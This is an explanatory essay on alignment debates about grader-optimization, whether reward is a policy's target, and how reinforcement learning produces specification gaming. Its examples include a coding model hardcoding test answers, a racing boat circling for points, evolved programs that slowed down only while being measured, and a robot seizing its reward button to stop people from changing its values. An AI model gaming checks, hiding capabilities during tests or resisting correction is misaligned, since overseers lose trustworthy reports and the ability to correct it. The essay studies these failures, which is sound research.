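The most sustained criticism came from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. He agreed that an agent aiming at ratings may trick its rater, but argued that any AI capable enough to be useful must produce strongly selected plans, and that the result will be bad if the selection is slightly off target. In an agent with instilled values, the corresponding danger is that the values are wrong. Shah asked why the mother would get value-child rather than "almost-value-child", who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse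 grades.

Turner found this kind of argument vague and asked for a mechanism. He also said that an agent's values need not be perfect. Shah had not claimed otherwise, and he agreed that deleting one small influence would not destroy a value. Shah was worried about influences that training adds by mistake. If the AI carries out a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, and its trainers take the pictures for diamonds and reward it, they strengthen an influence in favour of making pictures. Or they might reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" when it does lead to diamonds, and the AI could later use greater abilities to fill the universe with clear quartz.

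That AI is not trying to fool a grader. By its own standards it wanted quartz, so its ability to reflect does not help the people who trained it. If values steer optimization, as Turner maintains, an agent with a wrong value can use all of its intelligence to pursue that value.

In his third essay, Turner replied to someone who made a similar point, that from the human's perspective such an agent is searching for differences between its values and what the human wants. Turner asked whether a child who likes mocha is searching for differences from a parent who likes latte. The child isn't, and the example shows that different values are often harmless. But Turner allowed that an AI that values paperclips would systematically choose plans that are bad for people. He attributed this to the AI's reasons for disempowering humans, not to the optimizer's curse. He may well be right about the cause,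 but a specification failure argument depends only on the bad result.

Shah's second objection was that a grader can have flaws as long as the agent cannot exploit them. Charles Foster, who defended Turner's side, answered that grader-optimization requires designers both to give the actor the intended target and to build a grader that withstands everything the actor can think of. With an agent that directly values diamonds, they only have to do the first.

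Shah thought that both tasks depend on evaluating the AI's plans accurately. He argued that trainers who can't do this will reward the wrong plans and instil the wrong values, while those who can already have a robust grader. He called the argument very loose and acknowledged that perhaps solving 80 percent of the evaluation problem is enough to instil good values, while a grader-optimizer needs more than 99 percent.

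Turner argued that trainers have to reward correctly only the situations that come up before the AI is smart enough to steer its own training, whereas a grader for an argmax planner has to be right about every plan the planner might consider. Suppose the trainers misjudge one plan in 10,000. If the AI tries 2,000 plans during training, the chance that they misjudge at least one is about 18 percent, and a single mistaken reward may have little effect. A search over a million plans would include about a hundred that they misjudge.

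That calculation favours Turner when errors are rare accidents, but much less when trainers have a blind spot. If they can never tell pictures from diamonds, they will reward pictures each time, and the rewards will make pictures more common in later attempts. This can happen even if the AI did not aim at the trainers' ratings. How accurate training must be to instil a value is therefore an empirical question, and neither man offered measurements.

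Turner had stressed that realistic agents compare only a few plans, while an argmax planner considers all of them. Shah's third objection was that the few plans a capable agent considers are not a random sample, so it matters where they came from. The plans might closely resemble ones people have tried before, which would make the agent safer for a time, but developers will eventually want new ones. They might come from a safe subset, but then somebody has to explain what the subset is and why the agent would stay within it. If the agent's values influence which plans it considers, those values could be subtly wrong. If nothing selects the plans strongly, the agent probably isn't very capable.

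Turner answered that training shapes how an agent comes up with plans, as well as what it values. An AI rewarded for making diamonds will tend to think of plans about diamonds, while one rewarded for a grader's high output will have learned tricks for dealing with graders and will readily think of plans like studying the grader's code. Shah did not dispute this difference, but noted that it shifts the argument to what trainers reward and when. Turner had mostly set that question aside in his essays to compare the motives agents have once trained.

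After a conversation with Turner, Shah also examined what happens when the AI keeps improving after training. Shah doubted that an agent with good values can just be left to grow, because many people given the power to edit their own brains would not be careful enough to avoid destroying themselves. A grader would have to keep up with an ever smarter actor, but a good one could reject plans that make the actor much smarter without improving the grader to match. It could also see the reasoning behind a plan, which helps when the finished plan is, for example, an instruction to synthesize a DNA sequence and release it in a pond.

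Foster came to agree that agents with direct values were not obviously better, though he still thought them more promising. Shah leaned towards grader-optimizers for tasks in which people don't yet know what they want, such as help with philosophy, because an evaluation process lets people postpone a decision that they would have to settle before training a value into an agent. His own plan was to oversee training with a robust grader and accept whatever motives resulted, and he was not recommending that anyone set out to build a grader-optimizer.

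### Choosing by an evaluation and wanting it to be high

Any agent that plans needs some way of comparing plans, so Turner has to explain why this doesn't make every planner a grader-optimizer. If he thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun, he is using an evaluation but aiming at a good day. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find and execute the plan that he would evaluate as the most fun. In another of his examples, a man named Bill wants only to believe that he has acquired real diamonds, and studies neuroscience in order to delude himself better. Someone who uses the same mental faculties to track down stolen diamonds is not aiming at a belief. A commenter likened this to the difference between people in general, who do what seems to them a good idea, and hedonists, who think about how to make things feel good,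 and Turner found nothing to disagree with in the comparison.

Whether an agent aims at ratings makes no difference at the final step of a decision. If an agent that wants diamonds and an agent that wants high ratings choose from the same plans with the same ratings, and each takes the highest-rated plan, they take the same one and are equally subject to the optimizer's curse.

The two agents Turner distinguishes should search different numbers of plans. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the top-rated plan's rating kept rising as the search widened, long after its true value had begun to fall. An agent that wants true value and knows how its errors are distributed should therefore stop at around 100 plans, where the result is fairly good, while an agent that wants a high rating should continue to a million, where the result is worthless.

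But the first agent does well only because it understands its own errors. If it wrongly believed they were normally distributed, it too would search all million plans and end up with a nearly worthless one. Turner's reflective agents avoid the traps they can foresee. Wanting diamonds gives them a reason to watch for other traps, but they still don't know where to look.

These failures may not be errors by the agent's own standards. Shah described an AI that values diamonds and discovers a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. To decide whether the product still counts as diamond, the AI has to examine its own concept, and its search for efficiency puts pressure on that concept wherever the boundary is vague. Foster replied that such an AI would want to protect its concept and would look for savings that raise no such doubts. That seems plausible, but the concept it would protect is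 the one that training gave it. Bill makes no mistake when he deludes himself, because having diamonds was never his goal. His behaviour is an error only by the standard of someone who wanted him to have real diamonds. Shah pointed out that Bill might even be cautious and study consciousness first, in case the procedure left somebody else to enjoy the delusion.

The same reasoning undermines Foster's argument that a grader-optimizer works against its own interests and would abandon this way of thinking on reflection. An agent that wants only high ratings has no other interests that pursuing them could harm. Shah's example was AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximizes the reward it receives. AIXI would gain nothing, by its own standards, by stopping. Foster conceded that he had claimed too much.

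Turner's sketch of a value-driven agent shows how hard it is to distinguish such an agent from a grader-optimizer by its design. The program starts with a plan to do nothing. It generates five possible changes, predicts the consequences of each, adopts the first that leads to more expected diamonds, and repeats the process. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary planner searching for high outputs from a diamond grader, and asked what would turn it into a grader-optimizer. Turner first said that one would replace the module that counts predicted diamonds with one that predicts the diamond module's output. Shah replied that the planner would remain the same, and that the new version might work well if the diamond module could recognise plans for deceiving it. Turner then added that the part that generates plans would also have to be different. He said he was still "somewhat confused" about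 where the line falls.

It matters a great deal whether an agent wants diamonds or only high ratings for its plans, even if the boundary between the two isn't sharp. But inspecting the planning code may not be enough to tell which kind of agent it is, since that can depend on what the agent learned in training.

### Competition, bad ideas and the need for planning

Dai's main worry was that an AI that doesn't argmax, or come as close to it as it can, would lose a fair contest against another developer's AI that does. Turner thought the opposite, because an argmax planner has to consider the plans most likely to mislead it and then spend effort defending its evaluations against them. An agent that avoids those parts of the search can use its resources better.

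Dai asked whether such an agent isn't still argmaxing over the plans that remain. Turner resisted that description, saying that he usually considers at most three plans himself and that most of his decision-making happens in the habits and snap judgments that produce them. He is right that searching every plan would be wasteful, and no real system could do it. But this doesn't fully answer Dai, who also worries about rivals that search more widely than a cautious agent but still consider only a small fraction of all plans. In the examples with normal errors, wider search kept improving the results. Whether caution makes an agent lose to such rivals depends on how its evaluator's errors behave at the scale of search that the competition favors.

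Dai also doubted that human behavior supports Turner's case. People don't argmax over all plans, but they still get scammed, join cults and invent crazy ideologies. Turner replied that most of these cases involve someone else who is optimizing ideas to win converts. Dai thought many bad religions and philosophies came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions, and Turner said he had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are. Dai added that an AI as competent as a whole human society might have to do as much thinking as one, much of it about unfamiliar questions, so it might come across dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner maintained that an agent that wants to avoid such ideas is in a far better position than one that is looking for them. That supports his preference for the first kind of agent, but it doesn't show that such an agent is safe.

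Dai compared the situation to charitable funding, where grantmakers choose among many proposals, some from people who mainly want the money. Nobody regards grantmaking as doomed because of this, and grantmakers try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner accepted that people should do this when applicants with motives of their own already exist, but he saw no reason to create such an applicant when designing a system from scratch.

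Another commenter thought Turner was advising developers not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans. The commenter wrote that this would be fine if planning wasn't useful, or if everyone agreed to do without it and trained agents didn't learn to plan internally. Otherwise, researchers would still have to find a way to get the benefits of planning safely. Turner said that he did not want to avoid planning, but objected to designs that make an agent want high ratings and so require a grader that can withstand the agent. He added that "if you give value-child bad values, he will kill you", and he offered no method for getting the benefits of search without the risks.

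Bostrom's paperclip maker wants paperclips and has no use for a high rating on its plans. Turner doesn't expect a paperclip-making AI to pursue its goals through grader-optimization. An AI that values human smiles, and paralyses people's faces to get them, doesn't need an evaluator to deceive either. Both scenarios require an agent that plans well and has the wrong target. Turner's critique bears on them only to the extent that it gives reason to think such a target is less likely, and that likelihood depends on what training puts into a policy.

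## What reward does to a policy during training

The simplest rule for turning rewards into changes in a policy is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. The policy tries an action, a reward follows, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, for example) by

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here a is the action that the policy sampled in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α is the learning rate, a small constant. The last term is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of that action fastest. A sampled action therefore becomes more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. A reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged.

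The rule comes from the aim of raising expected reward. With one situation and a few actions, expected reward is J = Σ π(a) R(a). Since ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇ log π(a), the gradient of J is

∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇ log π(a),

which is the average value of R ∇ log π(a) when the policy itself picks the actions. On average, then, each update is a step uphill in expected reward. But any single update depends only on what the policy happened to try.

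Suppose a robot has three possible actions. Putting a can in the bin earns a reward of 1, waiting earns 0, and pressing a lever behind a panel earns 100. The policy keeps a number z for each action and converts these numbers to probabilities by

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b).

At first, the robot bins a can about half the time, waits about half the time, and presses the lever once in a million attempts. The learning rate is 0.1.

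The first time the robot bins a can, the probability of binning rises from 50 to 52.5 percent. After about 540 attempts, it reaches 99 percent. The chance that the robot has pressed the lever by then is less than 0.06 percent. If it hasn't, the probability of pressing the lever has also fallen, to about one in five million per attempt, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and binning has taken a larger share.

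Reward alone shaped this policy, which earns about 0.99 per attempt even though 100 was available. The policy consists of three numbers, and none of them is an estimate of reward. If the developers stopped training and then set the reward for binning to zero, the robot would keep binning.

If the robot had happened to press the lever on its first attempt, that one update would have raised the probability of pressing it from one in a million to about 77 percent. The algorithm can therefore produce a policy that presses the lever, but only if a press is sampled during training.

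### Turner's claims

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) draws general conclusions from this mechanism. Turner later identified three claims in the essay, which need quite different amounts of evidence.

A policy trained with reinforcement learning need not be trying to get reward, as the robot with the lever shows, though the definition of reinforcement learning can suggest otherwise. A standard textbook describes it as learning to "maximize a numerical reward signal", and Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, says he used to believe that trained agents were trying to get reward.

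Turner also claims that reward functions do not express goals. A utility function ranks outcomes, whereas a reward changes a network. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws, but rewarding them helps the dog learn to stand. Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward is "not an optimization target at all", but later softened this to say that reward does not automatically describe the trained AI's values. The softer version is easier to defend because a developer can write a reward function to express a goal, such as by giving a chess program 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, even though the policy may not adopt that goal.

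The remaining claim is a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not mainly value their reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This definition is based on the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

Turner illustrates the prediction with a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While it works, the robot is presumably processing information about trash and cans, so each press strengthens habits like reaching for trash at the centre of its view. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes its behaviour. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since nothing in its training has made it want updates to its own network. It even has a reason to avoid the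 button, because pressing it would reinforce pressing it, and a robot that cares about tidiness can foresee that it would end up tidying less.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that such a robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. So an agent that is indifferent to reward may still take over the mechanism that delivers it. This reasoning applies whatever the agent values, so a robot that had come to value pictures of tidy rooms would also have reason to protect that value from correction.

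### Does training select for reward-seekers?

Training selects for high reward, but it does not follow that training will come to favour agents that want high reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce people who care mainly about spreading their genes. This counterexample shows that the inference from "selected for X" to "aims at X" is not valid in general, though it leaves open how often the conclusion is true.

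His more specific answer is that selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the environment, then agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that want to touch red things all do equally well, so training doesn't favor the ones that want reward.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, found this unconvincing. He expects training to favour a policy that understands the world well and chooses actions it expects to be rewarded, because it will outperform one that tries to complete the task. The two do equally well only if reward matches task completion exactly, which he called an extremely strong condition.

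Christiano is right that imperfect rewards create an advantage for policies that track the reward, but models that don't care about reward can have this advantage too. Suppose a coding model is trained on 1,000 tasks, each worth one point. The tests are correct for 980 tasks, but for the other 20 they reject every working program and accept hardcoded answers. A model that aims to write working programs can earn at most 980 points, while one that aims to pass tests can earn 1,000. If all the tests were correct, both could earn 1,000. Hardcoding answers to the 20 faulty tasks earns the extra 20 points regardless of why the model does it.

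Incomplete exploration is the other part of Turner's case. Some reinforcement learning algorithms have convergence theorems, which guarantee that the policy becomes optimal for its reward function under certain conditions. Value iteration, for instance, repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it, so a huge reward in a remote state eventually influences choices everywhere. Turner remarks that if this applied to people, very rewarding drugs on the other side of the world would force everyone to travel there. The guarantees require the learner either to know all the consequences in advance or to try everything often enough, which would soon destroy a real robot.

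This is a good reason not to rely on the theorems, but it makes the prediction depend on what the agent happens to try. Turner accepts that a robot that hits its reward button by accident early in training will become more likely to hit it again. In the lever example, one press was enough to have this effect. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

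Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, considered an agent whose first rewards all came from completing tasks. He thought it might come to want task completion, reward or both, and that the outcome would be hard to predict. Turner claimed that an agent won't try to maximize reward, but Byrnes would have written that it "won't necessarily" do so. Byrnes's weaker claim follows from the mechanism, while Turner's depends on facts about particular training runs.

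Turner has since narrowed the essay's claims. In November 2022 he withdrew a general statement that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and wrote instead that training uses reward to make certain kinds of actions more likely in certain situations. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building an explicit model of what its actions will cause. These methods include REINFORCE and PPO, a refinement of REINFORCE that developers have used widely on language models.

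### What a pretrained model already knows

Turner returned to the subject in an essay dated 19 December 2025 in *Reward Functions*, an index of LessWrong posts. People had asked him whether the many reports of language models hacking their tests had refuted him. He replied that those models were mostly gaming specifications, whereas he had written about agents whose goal is the reward signal itself. He kept all three claims but withdrew one of his arguments for the prediction.

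Turner's withdrawn argument was that if reward were to become an agent's main goal, this would have to start early in training, when the agent didn't yet know that reward existed. In 2022, Turner imagined a reader asking why an early agent would not think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it", and replied by asking why it would not equally well think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue". This is a fair reply for a robot that learns from scratch. But a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, including descriptions of reward and of AI systems that pursue it. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur in its first attempts, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen them.

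The policy-gradient rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model uses one of two ways of reasoning on each task. Reasoning about the task itself succeeds 60 percent of the time, and reasoning about what will score well succeeds 62 percent of the time. If p is the share of attempts that use reasoning about the score, the update changes its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by an average of

2α · p(1 − p) · 0.02

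per attempt. The growth depends on p, because training can only strengthen this reasoning when it occurs. With a learning rate of 0.01, and leaving aside luck in sampling, a share that starts at 1 percent takes about 270,000 attempts to reach one half. A share that starts at one in a million takes about 2.5 billion.

Pretraining may thus make a practically impossible development feasible. But prior knowledge is not sufficient, because if both ways of reasoning succeed equally often, the last factor in the formula is zero and neither gains on average. The outcome then depends on chance and on how the network generalizes, which this two-option model leaves out.

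Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Besides the point about prior knowledge, he worries that models have absorbed a stereotype that smart AIs always want reward, and may start to act it out. He also thinks developers could easily make a language model prioritize reward if they tried, perhaps by telling it to. He still predicts ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer on its own, and he has proposed a test that could prove him wrong.

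### Agents that plan over predicted reward

The restriction to model-free methods leaves out some of the most successful systems in the field. DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero plan by exploring a tree of possible continuations of a game. At each step of a simulated game, AlphaGo picks the move that maximizes

Q(s, a) + u(s, a),

where Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far after move a, and u is a bonus that encourages it to examine neglected moves. MuZero, a later program, does something similar but learns its own model of the game, including predictions of reward. It is natural to say that such programs aim at reward.

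Turner disagrees that reward is AlphaZero's target. AlphaZero usually can't search to the end of the game, so it uses a neural network to evaluate the positions where its search stops. That network learned from past rewards, and Turner argues that the whole system may therefore pursue something that correlated with reward, such as capturing pieces. He would accept that reward was the target if most of AlphaZero's strength came from searching directly over the reward signal.

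The writer Gwern Branwen replied that a wider search corrects such mistakes. As the search tree grows, more of its branches reach finished games with a known result, and these results outweigh the network's guesses. He compared the network to a cache, which stores answers so that the search doesn't have to recompute them. He also pointed out that such Go programs give up territory when they are ahead to make victory safer. This fits a reward that counts every win equally, and it is hard to explain if the program chooses moves to gain territory.

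How far each of them is right depends on the position. Near the end of a game, the search can reach final results, so its choices depend on the real reward. In an opening, no computer can search to the end of every line, so errors in the network can go uncorrected.

Even with a complete search, AlphaZero wouldn't be the agent Turner had in mind, because it couldn't plan to get reward without winning. Its model contains a board and the rules of a game, but not the computer it runs on or the memory where the result is stored. To plan to tamper with its reward, an agent must choose actions by the reward it predicts, and its model of the world must include the mechanism that produces the reward. AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, meets both conditions. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that real training leads toward anything like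 it.

These conditions help to settle an argument about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book describes a reinforcement learner as having one constant goal, "to maximize future reward", and calls wireheading a likely result once the learner's model of the world is good enough to suggest it. Turner cites this as a prime example of bad reasoning about reinforcement learning. One of his readers pointed out that Bostrom was describing algorithms that gradually build an evaluation of states and actions, which REINFORCE does not do. That is a fair defence of Bostrom's choice of subject but only a partial defence of his conclusion, which follows for an agent that plans by predicting its future reward signal. It doesn't follow for an agent that merely acts on evaluations learned from experience, because its evaluation of an act it has never tried, such as seizing the signal, may be high or low.

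People are a difficult case for both sides. They plan when a decision is important, yet many say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates a lifetime of pleasures. Turner takes this as evidence that learners come to value things like friends and dogs instead of reward. A commenter who had researched dopamine and human decision-making thought that people do pursue reward but are bad at it. He thought, for instance, that the vivid prospect of leaving a grieving family behind outweighs the pleasures a person can imagine. He expected more capable agents to pursue reward more strictly. Turner gave some support to the commenter's view in a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he wrote that he thought most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were very hungry.

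### When a simple rule trains a reward-seeking policy

Branwen also argued that Turner's conclusion can fail for model-free methods, because a simple training rule can produce a policy that itself learns, which is called meta-learning. His example is a machine with two arms, only one of which gives a reward.

A small network that receives no input trains on this machine with REINFORCE and learns to pull the left arm. The developers then stop training and move the reward to the right arm. The network keeps pulling left because, as Turner would predict, it learned an action that used to earn reward.

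Now the developers train a recurrent network, which carries information from each step to the next. They feed it the history of its rewards and occasionally swap which arm gives reward. After training, they freeze its parameters. When they next swap the arms, the network pulls the wrong one a few times, gets no reward, and switches to the other, even though its parameters haven't changed. In effect, the network has learned how often swaps occur and how many failures make one likely.

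The number of failures before a policy changes arms follows from ordinary probability. Suppose the good arm gives a reward half the time and the bad arm never does, with a 1 percent chance of a swap before each pull. After five failures in a row, the probability that the arms have been swapped is only about 39 percent. After six it is about 56 percent, so a policy that pulls the arm more likely to give a reward should change after the sixth failure.

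This shows that a simple training rule need not produce a simple policy. It is weaker evidence of reward optimization in Turner's sense, because the whole task here is to get reward, so completing the task and getting reward never conflict. Branwen himself notes that the trained network could be replaced by a one-line rule that repeats the last action if recent rewards are high enough and otherwise switches arms, so a policy can respond to reward without having it as a goal.

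Still, the training conditions in this example matter. The recurrent network tracks reward because the rewarded action kept changing and past rewards showed which one it was. The network that learned to pull left had no such information. Turner partly anticipated this in 2022. He wrote that a broad range of tasks could reinforce reward-based thinking more widely than habits suited to a single task, but would reinforce simply doing the rewarded activities just as strongly.

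### Optimized for reward and optimal for reward

Some of Turner's critics held that he was denying a truism. One wrote that reinforcement learning agents must by definition optimize reward, since people program them to do so. Another commenter suggested asking separately about the target of the learning algorithm and the target of the learned policy, rather than the target of "the agent", which could mean either. On this account, the critics are right about the algorithm, whose updates increase expected reward on average, but not necessarily about the policy.

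The distinction predates 2022. Turner credits the essay *Utility ≠ Reward* with pointing out that reward optimizes a trained agent without the agent necessarily optimizing for reward. A researcher who worked on the influential 2019 paper about learned optimization said its account of deception made sense only if training reinforces existing computations. Turner thought even people who could explain the mathematics often reasoned as if they had forgotten it.

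A researcher who had taught courses on reinforcement learning thought alignment researchers had long known that policy gradients give more weight to successful attempts, and that their mistake was to confuse "optimized for X" with "optimal for X". A policy is optimized for reward if training has pushed it toward higher reward. It is optimal for reward if no available policy earns more. The robot that bins cans is optimized for reward and earns 0.99, while the optimal policy presses the lever and earns nearly 100. Someone who predicts that the trained robot will press the lever because the optimal policy does will be wrong.

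The same mistake is possible in arguments about wireheading. The policy with the highest possible reward may be one that takes over the reward signal. The reward function would then favour that policy if training could find it, but developers can't infer from this which policy training will find.

The researcher also explained why the shortcut was tempting. Optimal agents are easier to analyse than half-trained ones, and people expected future systems to be close to optimal. Several of the most impressive programs of the mid-2010s, including AlphaGo, also had a component that searched for actions with a high learned score. He thought the later success of policy gradients on language models made that picture less accurate. But he warned against assuming that a policy trained by simple reinforcement can never become an intelligent optimizer, and the network with the two arms is evidence for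 this warning.

### What *AGI Ruin* assumes

In 2025, Turner criticized prominent thinkers who had forecast disaster from reward optimization and seemed to assume that reinforcement learning would produce such optimization by definition. His main example was *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a well-known list of 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to be lethal.

The text mostly does not support that reading. The revised edition of *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), denies in item 16 that training hard on an exact loss function (a score that training lowers, as it raises reward) makes an AI pursue that function in new circumstances. It gives the same example as Turner, that humans do not pursue genetic fitness. Item 17 adds that nobody knows how to put any particular goal into a system with current methods. These claims are close to Turner's conclusions.

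Turner's objection to item 16 is about the evidence. Yudkowsky calls evolution the only known case, but Turner thinks human learning is a better one. Each human brain learns from its own reward circuitry, and most people end up valuing much besides the activation of that circuitry. This has happened billions of times, and the process resembles AI training more than natural selection does. If Turner is right, item 16 has more support than Yudkowsky claimed.

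The passages about reward are largely conditional. Item 18 says that "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal", a powerful AI that strongly optimizes the signal will kill people, because it can get high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who assign it. Item 20 makes a similar point about an AI that perfectly learns and maximizes the ratings that humans give. Both items say that making reward the AI's target would not help, but neither claims that training will produce such an AI.

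Item 19 is closer to the view Turner describes. It says that, to the extent that current methods work at all, their design on paper only supports aligning an AI with functions of its sense data and rewards. Turner replies that nobody knows how to make a trained agent care about sense data or rewards either, and that training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, which may well concern objects in the world. The two disagree here, but item 19 also allows that a system's goal could end up pointing at something in the environment by accident, and says that human goals partly do.

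Yudkowsky's argument covers two cases. If training makes reward the AI's target, the AI has a reason to seize control of the reward. If training gives the AI some other target, nothing guarantees that the target is safe, since according to item 21 many different goals fit the same good behaviour in training. Turner's prediction, if correct, rules out the first case but not the second. The second case still depends on an AI that pursues its accidental goal competently enough to be dangerous. The policy-gradient rule alone doesn't imply that training will produce such an AI, and the robot that bins cans has no goal to pursue in that way.

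## How training produces gaming in a policy that does not seek reward

Suppose a coding model can respond to a task in two ways. It can hardcode the answers the tests expect, which always passes and earns a reward of 1.0. Or it can try to write a working program, which passes 60 percent of the time and earns 0.6 on average. Hardcoded programs are useless to the developers. At first, the model hardcodes in one attempt out of ten.

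The developers train it with the REINFORCE rule and a learning rate of 0.1, and the policy has one adjustable number for each response. In ten typical attempts the model hardcodes once, which raises the log-odds of hardcoding by 0.18. It also writes nine honest programs, of which five or six pass, and each pass lowers the log-odds by 0.02. The net effect of the ten attempts is a rise of about 0.07. If p is the probability of hardcoding, the average change per attempt is

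2 · 0.1 · p(1 − p) · (1.0 − 0.6) = 0.08 · p(1 − p).

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so on average the exploit keeps becoming more likely. The table uses the average updates, but in a real run, chance could speed up or delay the change.

| Attempts so far | Chance of hardcoding | Average reward | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.64 | 54% |
| 85 | 20% | 0.68 | 48% |
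| 166 | 50% | 0.80 | 30% |
| 248 | 80% | 0.92 | 12% |
| 332 | 90% | 0.96 | 6% |

A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. The policy never represents reward during training. Like the policy of the robot with the lever, it is just a few numbers, and it never predicts the test results or compares the two responses. A real language model has billions of parameters and may well represent its reward, but the example shows that it can learn to game a test without doing so.

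### Evolved creatures and a racing boat

Evolutionary search, the method that produced the radio circuit, provides more examples of gaming without planning. It keeps and varies the designs that score highest on a measure called the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who were surprised by the results of such searches. Sometimes the solutions were better than they expected, and often they were something the researchers didn't want.

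In 1994 Karl Sims tried to breed simulated creatures that could walk. He measured their fitness as their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that briefly reached a high speed by falling over, some with a somersault. Krcah later bred creatures to jump. Some scored well just by being tall, so he instead measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The search then produced a long pole with a heavy head, which kicked its foot up as it toppled and scored almost ten times better without jumping.

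GenProg repairs faulty software by evolutionary search, scoring candidate programs by the tests they pass. Given a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another project, the fitness function compared each program's output with target files. One candidate happened to delete those files when it ran, and because of how the researchers had written the comparison, every program in the population then received a perfect score. The candidate had no motive for tampering with the grader, and it gained no advantage over the other programs.

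Another case in the collection looks like deception. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to remove every mutation that made them replicate faster. His system measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs that spread were ones that stopped replicating when they received them. Ofria then randomized the inputs, and programs spread that only sometimes performed the tasks that raised their replication speed, which gave them a chance of passing the test. The programs knew nothing about the test, which had removed every fast replicator except those that were slow while being measured. If a language model behaved like this, observers would suspect that it knew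 about the test and was hiding what it could do.

Lehman and his co-organizers chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were interesting, so the collection doesn't show how often evolutionary search games its measure. But a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that all gaming comes from an agent planning over a grader. The search as a whole does optimize the grader's output, as the alternative account says. Turner's remedy of giving the agent a different aim still doesn't apply, because these creatures and programs had no aims.

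The best-known case from reinforcement learning is a boat that circles instead of racing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20 percent more on average than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps toward a goal, and notes that they made going in circles the optimal policy.

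The boat is weaker evidence than the evolved creatures, because OpenAI does not name the learning algorithm and some algorithms plan. But we can explain the behaviour without planning. If the boat sometimes hit a target, turned back and hit another, training would make turning back more common.

Language models now provide cases with a similar structure. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies models trained with reinforcement learning on inductive reasoning tasks, in which they must infer a general rule from labelled examples. The models often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule. The verifier (the program that checks answers) accepted these lists because it checked only whether each example got the right label. Such models can reason about a verifier, so their behaviour alone doesn't show whether they did.

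### Hackable pairs of rewards

The theorem by Skalse and colleagues is the most general result on when a flawed reward can be gamed. They define a proxy reward and a true reward as hackable if the two rank some pair of available policies in opposite order. In the coding example, the average reward is 0.6 + 0.4p and the share of tasks solved is 0.6(1 − p), so they rank any two policies with different values of p in opposite order.

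Whether a pair of rewards is hackable depends on which policies are possible. In another version of the cleaning-robot example from Skalse and colleagues, the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, while the proxy gives 1 for each clean room. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone, the proxy is unhackable, because cleaning more rooms is always worth more to the owner. Even the two least valuable rooms are worth 2.5 together, which is more than any single room. If the kitchen were worth 3, the proxy would be hackable, since it would give 2 for the attic and bedroom and only 1 for the kitchen, while the owner would value them at 2.5 and 3.

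If the kitchen is again worth 2 and the robot can act at random, the same two reward functions become hackable. One policy cleans the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten, for an average proxy reward of 1.1 and a true value of 1.15. Another cleans only the kitchen, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 2. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, although the owner gets much less from it.

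The general proof rests on the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts. If F_π(s, a) is the discounted number of times that policy π is expected to take action a in state s, then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F_π(s, a).

Each reward function therefore has a direction in the space of visit counts along which value rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small step raises the proxy's value and lowers the true value. Any set that contains a policy and all slight variations on it contains both ends of such a step. On such a set, as on the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is therefore unhackable only if the two rank the policies identically or one of them is constant.

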